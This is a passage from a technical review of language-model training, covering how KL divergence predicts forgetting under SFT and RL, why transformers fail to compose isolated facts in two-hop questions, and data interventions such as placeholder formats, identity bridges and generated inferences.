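The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and large when $q$ gives little probability to something common under $p$. Its value depends on the order of the distributions. If $p$ gives two answers 50% each and $q$ gives them 90% and 10%, then $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is 0.51 and $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ is 0.37.

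Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that the amount of forgetting depends on

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\,[\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)) \,]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. As Lambert remarks, this is surprising, because the questions come from the new task and yet the divergence predicts losses on old ones.

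Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for both SFT and RL, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their earlier ability and the SFT models lost much more, especially after mathematics training. A single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation across the language models. In a small image network, which they could train hundreds of times, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation, while the size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58%.

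RL tends to stay closer to the base model because it trains on answers the model already gives some of the time. Suppose the base model gives one correct answer with probability 0.4, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and wrong answers otherwise. RL raises both correct answers roughly in proportion, towards 0.8 and 0.2. SFT on references that always use the second answer pushes its probability towards 1. Both models end up always answering correctly, but the KL divergence from the base model, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, is 0.69 after RL and 2.30 after SFT.

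Shenfeld and colleagues call this preference for nearby solutions RL's Razor. They prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward, a basic form of RL converges to the perfectly accurate model closest to the base model, but the proof relies on conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. The proof also uses $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, the reverse of the divergence that best predicted forgetting, although the two predicted it almost equally well in the small network. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) notes this mismatch in direction and derives related results for the better predictor.

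Two more experiments suggest that the training answers matter more than the algorithm. For the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the model closest to its starting point, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. On the chemistry questions, training on only the model's own correct answers worked about as well as ordinary RL. A method that used other models' answers, both right and wrong, behaved like SFT.

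The theory doesn't explain the recovery that Jin and colleagues saw. Their RL run started from a model that SFT had already changed, so staying close to the starting point would preserve the damage. RL also moved the model's internal representations further from those of the best OOD checkpoint, so the recovery wasn't a simple return to an earlier state. RL doesn't always protect OOD accuracy, which fell on OMEGA's matrix problems.

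### Later tests of the KL account

Other researchers have found the same difference between SFT and RL but a less reliable link with KL divergence. In *GFT* (2026), SFT moved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B furthest from the base model and caused the most forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports less drift and less forgetting under RL, but the correlation between the two across all models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but each of these correlations came from just six data points, so they are weak evidence for or against a link.

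Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a more serious challenge in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained models that process images and text on five tasks in turn. With SFT, the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B was 62.8% when measured straight after each task and 40.3% at the end of the sequence. With GRPO, a common RL algorithm, it fell from 59.3% to 48.5%. The drop with RL was about half the drop with SFT, but it was still 11 points. On a set of general benchmarks, the original model averaged 59.5%, the RL model 53.1% and the SFT model 44.9%.

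Luo and colleagues argue that drift should be measured on the old tasks, and prove that

$$|\Delta| \le B \sqrt{\frac{H}{2} D_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in average reward on an old task, $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $D_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL divergence per token on that task's questions. With a reward of 0 or 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 limits the loss to 10 points, but a divergence of 0.01 is too large for the bound to rule out any loss. Drift on the new task can substitute for $D_{\text{old}}$ only if the two tasks are similar enough, which may be why the correlations vary so much between datasets.

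### What it costs to limit drift

One remedy is to penalise KL divergence during training. Luo and colleagues added such a penalty to GRPO, measuring the divergence on the new task's questions. Across three model sizes, the penalty always reduced learning and didn't consistently improve final accuracy. For the 4B model, it lowered accuracy straight after each task from 59.3% to 58.7% but raised final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%.

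Their method records which weights changed most during each task and penalises later changes to them. It scored 69.7% right after each task and 67.3% after the last one, compared with 70.1% and 55.9% for the best ordinary RL method. Protecting randomly chosen weights instead gave almost no benefit.

A penalty can also use general text in place of the new task's questions. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) adds one to the SFT loss:

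$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \sum_{s \in S} \sum_{t \in s} D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(t) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(t))$$

At each update, $S$ is a fresh sample of 100 sentences from Wikipedia and books, $t$ runs over their tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is closer to what Luo and colleagues' bound requires. Kaplan and colleagues' penalty, which protected known facts while reducing new learning only slightly, works similarly.

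Weight averaging needs no change to the training itself. It mixes the weights of the base model, $\theta_0$, with those of the fine-tuned model, $\theta$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

In *Feature Protection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared it with other remedies by fine-tuning CLIP, a pretrained image model, on ImageNet. For each method, the table shows the setting with the highest average OOD accuracy, which slightly overstates how well they all perform.

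| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3% | 58.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.5% | 53.8% |
| Weight averaging, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 80.5% | 63.5% |
| Penalty on changes in output | 82.5% | 62.2% |
| Penalty on absolute weight changes | 79.9% | 61.6% |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 75.8% | 59.0% |

Averaging lowered ID accuracy by one point and raised OOD accuracy by nearly ten. The penalty on changes in output, which plays much the same role as a KL penalty, improved both scores. LoRA had the worst trade-off. Its smallest version lost almost six points of ID accuracy and gained five OOD, and a larger version, with rank 32, scored 79.6% ID and 56.9% OOD.

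The trade-offs were different on a second dataset, where the models trained on photographs and the OOD test used drawings and paintings. Averaging with the same $\alpha$ lowered ID accuracy from 99.0% to 94.4% and raised OOD accuracy from 50.8% to 57.0%. LoRA lost three points of ID accuracy and did no better OOD than full fine-tuning.

Keeping a model close to its starting point may reduce ID accuracy more for language models that are learning to reason than it did for CLIP. CLIP could already classify two-thirds of the ImageNet test images correctly before fine-tuning, so it didn't need to change much. A model that starts near zero on a new kind of puzzle has to change more, so the same restriction would probably lower its ID accuracy further.

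## Why models fail to combine facts they have learned

A model can recall two facts perfectly and still fail an OOD question that requires combining them. Suppose a model has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Each of these is an atomic fact, a single relation between two entities. "When was Barack's wife born?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires joining the two facts through Michelle, whom the question doesn't name. Researchers call the linking entity, here Michelle, the bridge.

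If the model is allowed to write out its reasoning, it can name Michelle first and then give her birth year, which makes the task much easier. Most experiments in this section require an immediate answer, so the model has to recall both facts without writing the first one down.

### A test with invented facts

It is hard to know which combinations of real facts appeared in a model's pretraining data. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this problem by inventing a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 relations to other entities, giving 40,000 atomic facts. They trained small transformers from scratch on data from this world, so the models weren't fine-tuned, but the researchers knew everything in their training data.

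The training data contained every atomic fact, along with two-hop examples that used only 95% of those facts. The in-distribution test joins two facts from this 95% in a pair that was missing from training. The out-of-distribution test joins two facts from the remaining 5%, which the model saw only on their own.

In the running example, if the training data included "Barack's wife was born in Chicago" and "Malia's mother was born in 1964", both facts would be practised, and asking when Barack's wife was born would be an ID question. If the model had seen both facts but no two-hop example that used either, the same question would be OOD. In both cases the training data contains everything needed for the answer.

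### Grokking

The model reached over 99% accuracy on its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point its ID accuracy had never exceeded 9.2%, so it seemed to have memorised the two-hop examples without learning to combine facts. But ID accuracy kept rising as training continued on the same data, and came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Generalisation that comes long after a model has fitted its training data is known as grokking.

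OOD accuracy stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps. The extra training therefore widened the generalisation gap by about 90 points.

How long grokking took depended on the ratio of two-hop examples to practised facts, which was 7.2 in the main experiment. At a ratio of 18, ID accuracy reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio didn't speed up generalisation, but larger models needed fewer steps. None of these changes helped with OOD questions.

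### Two lookups in different layers

A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector for every token using that token's vector and those of earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues used two methods to examine these vectors in their eight-layer model. The logit lens shows which token a vector would predict if the model stopped at that layer. Causal tracing replaces one vector with its counterpart from a slightly different question, such as one about Barack's mother, to test whether the answer changes.

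After grokking, the model answered ID questions in two steps. The lower layers combined "Barack" and "wife", so that by layer 5 the vector at "wife" represented Michelle. The upper layers then combined Michelle with "born" and retrieved 1964. The vector at "wife" already represented Michelle before grokking began, but its influence on the final answer grew during grokking, which suggests that the model was slowly learning the second step.

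Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that already fits its training data switches from memorising answers to combining facts because combining takes less storage. A model that memorises everything must store 40,000 atomic facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, or 313,600 items. The two-step method needs the atomic facts in the lower layers and a second copy of the practised ones in the upper layers, at most 78,000 items. Training with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours the method that stores less. Stronger weight decay made grokking faster, as this explanation predicts.

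The need for a second copy also explains the OOD failure. Training doesn't lead the upper layers to store a fact that never appears as the second step of a two-hop example. If Michelle's birth year is an isolated fact, the lower layers can supply it when someone asks about Michelle directly, but the upper layers can't retrieve it when the question is about Barack's wife. The lower layers still identified the bridge correctly in OOD questions, so the problem lay in the second lookup.

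To test this account, the researchers made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so that every stored fact was available at both steps. OOD accuracy then rose, although much more slowly than ID accuracy.

### Why comparison works

Wang and colleagues also trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, for example to decide whether Barack is older or younger than Michelle. As before, the model saw some facts only on their own and generalised only through grokking, but this time it also learned to answer the OOD questions.

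Comparison and composition both require two facts, but composition is harder because the second lookup depends on the result of the first. A model can look up Michelle's age without knowing Barack's, but it can't look up the birth year of Barack's wife until it knows who she is. In the comparison task, the lower layers retrieved both ages in parallel and the upper layers only compared them. Isolated facts were stored in the same place as practised ones, so the model didn't need a second copy.

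### Which of the two facts causes the failure

An OOD question in this experiment contains two isolated facts. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, also tested questions with only one isolated fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern and then trained a version with shared weights. The table applies their results to the running example.

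| Barack's wife is Michelle | Michelle was born in 1964 | Ordinary transformer | Accuracy with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Succeeds after grokking | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Fails | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Fails | 84% |

An isolated fact can thus become usable in the first step but not in the second. Ye and colleagues confirmed this by removing some practised facts from only the second position in the training examples. The model then failed on ID questions that needed those facts in the second step, but did as well as before on other questions, including those that used the same facts in the first step. In three-step questions, too, the model could use an isolated fact only in the first step.

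A transformer processes text from left to right, so its vector at "wife" depends only on "Barack's wife" and is the same whether the sentence continues with "is Michelle" or "was born in 1964". Training on the single fact therefore also trains the first step of the two-hop question.

Learning a fact on its own doesn't train the model's upper layers to do the second lookup in a two-hop question. When the model learns Michelle's birth year, the lower layers find 1964 and the upper layers only have to pass it on to the output. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple linear formula reproduced almost exactly what the upper layers did with single facts, but not what they did with two-hop questions. They then trained only the upper layers on isolated facts, supplying each entity as an internal vector instead of a word. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, which is good evidence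 that the model had been failing at the second lookup.

Even the success with isolated first facts depends on the training data: it appeared when 80% of the facts were practised, but not when 50% or 30% were. Ye and colleagues call it illusory because it relies on vectors that the practised facts have already shaped. That seems a little harsh, since the model does use the isolated fact to reach the right answer, but the success doesn't show that the model has learned a rule it can apply to any fact.

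### Doubts about the circuit

A model with this two-step circuit can still fail to combine some of the facts it learns later. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, using transformers with shared weights, which can learn to answer OOD questions. After training the models, they taught them 2,000 new atomic facts. The models could soon use a new fact in the first step, but when a question needed one in the second step, they found the bridge and still failed to answer.

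This result is awkward for the storage explanation. If the layers share their weights, a new fact should be available at both steps as soon as the model has learned it. The form in which the bridge reaches the second step may matter as well. In Zhang and colleagues' ordinary transformer, the internal vector for a bridge such as Michelle had a cosine similarity of about zero with the early-layer vector for the same entity given as an input word. With shared weights the similarity was 0.81, which is high but still leaves room for a mismatch. (This is a possible explanation, not one that either experiment tested.)

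He and colleagues also argue that grokking doesn't create a new way of reasoning. Their models answered in-distribution questions by the same route before and after it. When the training examples included every isolated fact in both positions, the models reached the same circuit in about 0.3 million steps instead of 1 million. On this view, the long training mostly connects more facts to an existing route.

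He and colleagues' third finding, that a model reached high accuracy without the circuit, is less secure. With extra training examples of isolated facts in the second position only, the model's accuracy curve looked like ordinary grokking, but the correct bridge was no longer readable in the middle layers with the logit lens. However, Ye and colleagues had found that whether a bridge is readable this way is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. In their experiments, 92% of practised bridges were readable before the model had learned to combine facts at all. The stronger evidence for the finding is that He and colleagues' apparently grokked models later failed to combine new facts with old ones.

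It is also unclear how closely these experiments resemble language-model training. Most train the model to predict only the final answer, whereas pretraining trains it to predict every token. SFT on short answers is closer to these experiments, because the prompt doesn't count towards the loss. Zhang and Chen (2026) compared the two training objectives in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. An ordinary eight-layer transformer never exceeded 1.2% accuracy on OOD questions with either objective. This result alone shows little, because the model had barely learned to combine facts of any kind. It had only two two-hop examples per practised fact, and its ID accuracy also stayed below 32%.

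Their more informative result comes from a model that runs the same layers twice and passes the bridge to the second run as if it were an ordinary input word. When trained only on answers, the model ended with an OOD accuracy of 96 to 100%. When trained on every token, it peaked at 78% on average and then declined, ending at 14 to 86% depending on the random seed, although it still recalled both facts during the decline. An architecture change that solves the problem in one laboratory setting may therefore work less well in pretraining, where models are trained on every token. Changes to the data can also help, as Venuto and Venuto (2026) found in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* when they altered the format of the single facts.

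### People who never appear in combinations

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) moved the experiment from abstract symbols to English sentences. The researchers invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy, and attributes such as a birthday, university and employer. They pretrained small GPT-2 models on biographies of all these people, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA to answer questions.

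For half of the people, the "exposed" group, the pretraining text could also include two-hop statements such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". The other half appeared only in ordinary biographies, and their friends and enemies all came from that half too. The table shows accuracy for five of the nine kinds of pretraining text the researchers tried. "Structured" text gives facts as labelled lists of entities and relations.

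| Added pretraining text | Exposed people, two-hop | Other people, single facts | Other people, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured single facts only | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| English two-hop statements, friend not named | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| English two-hop statements, friend named | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Structured two-hop statements, friend not named | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| All four kinds of two-hop statement | 76% | 82% | 1% |

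No format raised two-hop accuracy above chance for people outside the exposed group. Some formats also made the model worse at recalling single facts about these people, which could explain part of the failure. But the success rate was still zero when Karmim and colleagues counted only questions for which the model knew both component facts. A model with a Llama-style architecture showed the same pattern.

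The success with exposed people is harder to interpret because the pretraining text could already have stated the answers, even though the test questions were new to the fine-tuning stage. A model that had read where Marcus Halloway's friend was born might remember the sentence. This would also explain why naming the friend in every statement didn't help, and why accuracy on three-hop questions stayed near 1%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models fail to combine isolated facts than that exposure teaches them to combine facts. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable method.

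Updating all the weights instead of using LoRA didn't solve the problem. A model pretrained without two-hop text and fine-tuned this way reached 99% on two-hop questions about the half of the population that supplied its fine-tuning questions. But its accuracy on single facts about everyone else fell to 1%, so it had forgotten the facts it would have needed to combine.

### Knowing a fact and using it

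All the models so far were small and trained from scratch. Large pretrained models can also fail to combine facts they learn in fine-tuning, even though they have read many examples of combined facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented facts. All four recalled the single facts perfectly but remained at chance on two-hop questions unless they could write out their reasoning.

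Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, call this the knowing–using gap. They took real but obscure facts from a biomedical and an academic database, and checked that the base models could answer no more than about 6% of the questions. They then fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on 1,000 facts at a time, with no two-hop examples.

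Some test questions required chaining facts. For example, a model that had learned which protein is expressed in the embryo and which drug targets that protein had to say which drug targets proteins expressed in the embryo. Others asked for an intersection, such as the protein that carries both of two named drugs. The table gives biomedical results for four of the models. The "chaining after transfer" column comes from an intervention described below.

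| Model | Single facts | Chaining | Chaining after transfer | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% | 79.5% |

The contrast resembles the one between composition and comparison, since an intersection question names both starting points and the model can look them up in parallel. Intersection questions are also easier because the protein that carries both drugs is already the trained answer to a question about each drug, so a model can often succeed by repeating a memorised answer.

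Learning to combine facts also took longer than learning the facts themselves. In separate runs, each training Qwen2.5-1.5B on only the facts needed for one question, the model knew the facts after an average of 11 passes through the data. In the minority of runs where it learned to answer the chaining question reliably, it did so after 17. Dai and colleagues suggest that learning stalls because the loss is almost zero once the model has memorised the facts, so further training changes the model little.

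### Moving a fact to another layer

To find out where the unused knowledge was, Dai and colleagues copied the internal vector for the first entity in the question, such as "embryo", from one layer to another and let the model continue. This added no new information, yet it raised Qwen2.5-7B's chaining accuracy from 12.4% to 50.4%. Copying worked best from early or late layers into middle ones. They conclude that fine-tuning stores new facts where the model can use them to answer direct questions, but doesn't reliably make them available in the middle layers, where multi-step reasoning takes place.

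This fits the laboratory finding that a fact can be available to one part of the network and not to another. Moving a vector from a late layer back to a middle one also sends it through some layers twice, much as shared weights do. But the second pass can't be the whole explanation, because moving vectors forward from early layers helped too.

The measured improvement is an upper bound, because a question counted as solved if any combination of source and destination layer gave the right answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, that allowed 1,296 attempts per question. Chaining accuracy rose from 11.4% to 54.2%, compared with 18.4% when the researchers inserted vectors from unrelated questions. But the unrelated vectors went back into the layer they came from, which allowed only 36 attempts per question, so the extra attempts may explain some of the difference.

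A change to the training loss gives cleaner evidence, because nobody needs to choose the best layers separately for each question. Dai and colleagues added a term that pulls the middle-layer vector for the entity towards its late-layer vector:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{i \in T} \frac{\lVert h_i^{\text{mid}} - h_i^{\text{late}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_i^{\text{late}} \rVert^2}$$

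Here $T$ is the set of tokens that name the entity, $h_i^{\text{mid}}$ and $h_i^{\text{late}}$ are the vectors for token $i$ halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. The term's gradient flows only through the middle vector, and the late one is held constant. In Qwen2.5-3B, chaining accuracy rose from 9.6% to 18.7%, while recall of single facts fell slightly, from 99.5% to 97.8%. Chaining accuracy improved in all four models tested, which supports the proposed mechanism, but Qwen2.5-3B still failed more than four-fifths of the chaining questions.

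### Familiar facts in large models

Large models can combine some facts they learned in pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without writing any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%.

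These scores show that transformers can sometimes combine facts internally. They don't contradict the laboratory results, because well-known facts probably appear in many combinations in pretraining data and would count as practised. A fact that first appears in a small fine-tuning dataset is much more likely to be isolated.

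## Training data that helps models combine new facts

If a model can't combine a fact because that fact never appeared in a combination, one possible remedy is to add combinations to the training data. Karmim and colleagues did this for one group of their invented people, and it helped only with that group. This kind of intervention widens the generalisation gap because it raises the ID score without changing the OOD score.

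To raise OOD accuracy, the training data has to change how the model learns the isolated facts, those that appear in no two-hop example.

### Placing a fact where the second lookup happens

A transformer that has learned to answer two-hop questions looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. A fact that appears in training only on its own is missing from the upper layers. Venuto and Venuto tried to fix this by showing the model each single fact a second time, in the position it would occupy as the second half of a two-hop question.

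Their data reduces every fact to a few tokens. The table shows how the running example would look.

| Training item | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Michelle | born | – | 1964 |
| Two-hop example | Barack | wife | born | 1964 |
| Single fact, new format | placeholder | Michelle | born | 1964 |

In the two-hop example, the model computes "Michelle" at position 2 and must then retrieve her birth year at position 3. The new format puts the word "Michelle" at position 2 and has the model predict the same birth year at position 3. The placeholder is a meaningless token excluded from the loss, so the new item contains no more information than the ordinary single fact.

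The main experiment used 200 entities and 20 relations, with one fact for each entity-relation pair, or 4,000 in all. Two-hop training examples used only 95% of the facts, and the OOD test combined pairs of facts from the other 5%. The model was an eight-layer transformer similar to GPT-2, trained from scratch on all the single facts and on 12.6 two-hop examples per fact.

OOD accuracy stayed near zero with the original data, but when the training data also included every fact in the new format, it rose late in training, as in grokking, and eventually reached 100%. The model still learned the ID questions, so the gap between ID and OOD accuracy closed.

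Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the intervention one at a time.

| Facts shown in the new format | Two-hop examples | OOD result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Near zero |
| All | Yes | Complete success |
| Isolated facts only | Yes | Failure |
| All practised facts, some isolated facts | Yes | Partial success |
| All | No | Failure, on ID questions too |

The most surprising result is the failure when only isolated facts appear in the new format. Ye and colleagues had found that a model must be trained on a fact in the second position before it can use the fact there, but this failure shows that such training isn't enough. The practised facts, those used in two-hop examples, must also appear in the new format. Venuto and Venuto suggest that because the practised facts occur in both the two-hop examples and the new format, the model learns to process both in the same way and can then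 use the isolated facts too. Without this overlap, the model could treat the new format as a separate task.

The partial success suggests that each fact has to be shown in the second lookup, because the model doesn't learn a general rule for moving facts there. The last row shows that the new format alone doesn't teach the model to combine facts.

The intervention arguably makes the OOD questions less out-of-distribution, since the model has now practised the second step with every fact it needs. However, the isolated facts still never appear in a two-hop example. The method also needs little extra data, adding 4,000 items in a small world with 80,000 possible two-hop questions.

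The results were weaker in a world with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, where each entity still had only 20 facts. OOD accuracy rose much later and hadn't reached 100% when training stopped. Venuto and Venuto expect that it would have reached 100% with longer training, but they didn't have the computing power to check. Showing only some of the isolated facts in the new format didn't help at all.

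### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tried to do without two-hop examples. Their models learn to output "Michelle" after "Barack, wife" and "1964" after "Michelle, born". These two tasks don't require the model to represent Michelle the same way as an answer and as an input. The researchers showed that the two representations differed by replacing "Michelle" in "Michelle, born" with the internal vector the model had computed for "Barack, wife". The model could then no longer produce "1964".

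The identity bridge is an extra training item that maps a bridge entity to itself, so that given "Michelle", the model must output "Michelle". In the simplest setting, with one possible first relation and one possible second relation, adding these items raised OOD accuracy to nearly 100%. When the researchers removed or corrupted some of the items, accuracy closely followed the share left intact, so the method also seems to work one entity at a time.

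Lin and colleagues explain the effect with a one-layer model in which every input token gives a score to every possible answer and the scores add up:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} W_{x_t}$$

Here $W_{x_t}$ is the row of scores for token $x_t$. The identity item and the birth-year fact together give Michelle's row high scores for both "Michelle" and "1964". Barack's row needs a high score for "Michelle", because she is his wife. Gradient descent favours a low-rank table of scores, which roughly means that rows share as much structure as the training data allows. Barack's row therefore comes to resemble Michelle's and gains a high score for "1964" too. The token "born" raises the scores of all years, so the model answers "Barack, wife, born" with 1964. Lin and colleagues prove that, in this setting and with enough entities, the right answer scores highest on every two-hop question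 if training includes identity items, and on none if it doesn't.

But the model has learned a shortcut that associates Barack directly with 1964, without looking up Michelle's birth year. If the data also includes Barack's mother, born in 1942, his row acquires high scores for both years. A model that only adds scores can't use the token "wife" to choose between them, because the token adds the same scores whoever the husband is. In the experiments, OOD accuracy fell steadily as the number of first relations rose from one to nine, both in the one-layer model and in small transformers with modern architectures. Starting from smaller weights or using stronger weight decay reduced this drop.

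Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, prove a related theorem about a simplified transformer. They claim that entities with a shared property acquire similar internal features, so a further property learned for one carries over to the other. An identity bridge gives Barack and Michelle a shared property, because Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle is Michelle. With identity items, the cosine similarity between the features of "Barack" and "Michelle" approaches 1 and the two-hop error falls to zero. Without them, the similarity stays close to zero and the model does no better than guessing. In GPT-2, the success rate was 99.7% and the similarity was 0.96 with identity items, compared with 0% and 0.02 without them.

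The two-hop question in Xu and colleagues' test leaves out the first relation, so the model is given only "Barack, born" and has to answer 1964, which is false as a statement about Barack. The theorem shows that properties spread between entities with similar features, which is weaker than showing that a model can follow a chain of relations. Lin and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned large pretrained models on real facts. For two-hop questions that the models had learned to answer, naming a novel and asking where it "was born", without mentioning its author, also made the author's birthplace more likely.

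The order of training can matter as well. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on analogies, for example that chairs and sofas are both used for resting and that a sofa is furniture, and tested whether it would classify a chair as furniture. It succeeded 84% of the time when it learned everything together and 75% when it learned the category last. When it learned the fact linking the two objects last, it succeeded only 34% of the time. (They didn't run the same comparison for two-hop questions.)

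Venuto and Venuto tried identity items in their own world, where any of 20 relations could come first or second. Accuracy on two-hop questions stayed at zero. But they had removed all two-hop examples from this run, and their placeholder format also failed without them. The result confirms that the identity bridge works poorly on complex data, but it doesn't show whether identity items would help alongside two-hop examples.

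It's also unclear what an identity bridge would add to a large language model. Lin and colleagues think pretraining already provides one, since pretrained models can repeat a word on request. But Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned four pretrained models on invented facts, and the models failed to combine the facts without written reasoning, even though they could presumably repeat names. Either a model can repeat a name without representing it in the same way as input and output, or having the same representation isn't enough for it to combine facts.

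### When every token counts towards the loss

The choice of tokens that the model has to predict can also help or harm composition. Zhang and Chen compared training on the answer alone with training on every token, as in pretraining. In a sentence such as "Barack's wife's birth year is 1964", the facts determine the answer but not the words before it. After "Barack's wife's", the text could continue with any of Michelle's relations, such as her birth year. A model trained on every token also learns which continuations happen to occur in its training set.

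Out-of-distribution composition appeared only in the models that Zhang and Chen designed to run the same layers twice, and even in the most reliable of these designs it weakened when all tokens were counted.

The decline affected only OOD questions and came from the second hop. At the end of training, the first hop still produced the right bridge for at least 86% of OOD questions in 17 of 18 training runs, and supplying the correct bridge by hand raised OOD accuracy by at most 18 points.

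The randomness of the tokens before the answer was one possible cause. Because Zhang and Chen had generated the data themselves, they could replace each unpredictable target token with a probability distribution over all possible continuations. They first tried the exact frequencies in the training set, then frequencies that treated all entities alike. The table shows the OOD accuracy of their most reliable design, averaged over six runs.

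| Training targets | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, as it appears in the text | 78% | 49% |
| Every token, with training-set frequencies | 93% | 73% |
| Every token, with the same frequencies for all entities | 93% | 58% |
| Answer only | 99% | 99% |

Smoother targets raised the peak and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Using the targets that treated all entities alike, Zhang and Chen then stopped training the model to predict the tokens before the answer in two-hop sentences, but still trained it to predict those tokens in single facts. OOD accuracy stayed at 99 to 100% in all six runs. Learning to predict the wording of two-hop sentences therefore seems to damage the second lookup for isolated facts, though they don't know how.

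Another of their designs created a more direct conflict by using the same internal vector to find the bridge and to predict the next word of the question. When the loss included every token, the model never learned to answer OOD questions. Removing only the conflicting target raised ID accuracy from 3% to 100% and OOD accuracy to 93%, though OOD accuracy later fell to 6%.

SFT on question-answer pairs should avoid some of this problem, but fine-tuning on plain documents usually computes the loss on every token. These experiments used small models and one sentence pattern, so it's uncertain how much harm the same effect would do in ordinary text.

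### Adding reversals and inferences

Another approach is to train on the consequences of facts as well as the facts themselves, rather than changing the facts' format. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) had a language model write out these consequences. They started from the observation that a model often reasons better about facts in its prompt than about facts it learned in fine-tuning. For example, a model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" may fail to say who A's child is (the reversal curse), but it can usually answer if the sentence is in its prompt.

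Their method uses the first ability to improve the second. In a local version, the researchers ask the model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. In a global version, they put the whole training set in the prompt and ask the model to work out what follows from one document combined with the rest. They then add the results to the fine-tuning data. At test time, the model answers without any of the documents in its prompt.

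They tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on several sets of invented facts. One set, with 3,600 training examples, describes fictional celebrities. For some of them, the name always comes before the description in training. The test reverses this by giving the description and four names to choose from, so guessing would score 25%. Ordinary fine-tuning scored almost zero because the model chose names that had followed descriptions in training. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was right nearly every time, and fine-tuning on the expanded data did about as well.

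The training set also contained a second group of celebrities, described in both orders. Training on both orders for this group didn't teach the model to reverse facts about the first group. Karmim and colleagues similarly found that practice with facts about exposed people didn't carry over to other people.

The gains were smaller but clear on 100 made-up comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and on 69 syllogisms. The most realistic test used 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words replacing the real ones so that pretraining couldn't help. For example, if "gruds" replaces "dogs", "abmes" replaces "mammals" and "rony" replaces "warm-blooded", a model might read that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, then have to infer that gruds are rony.

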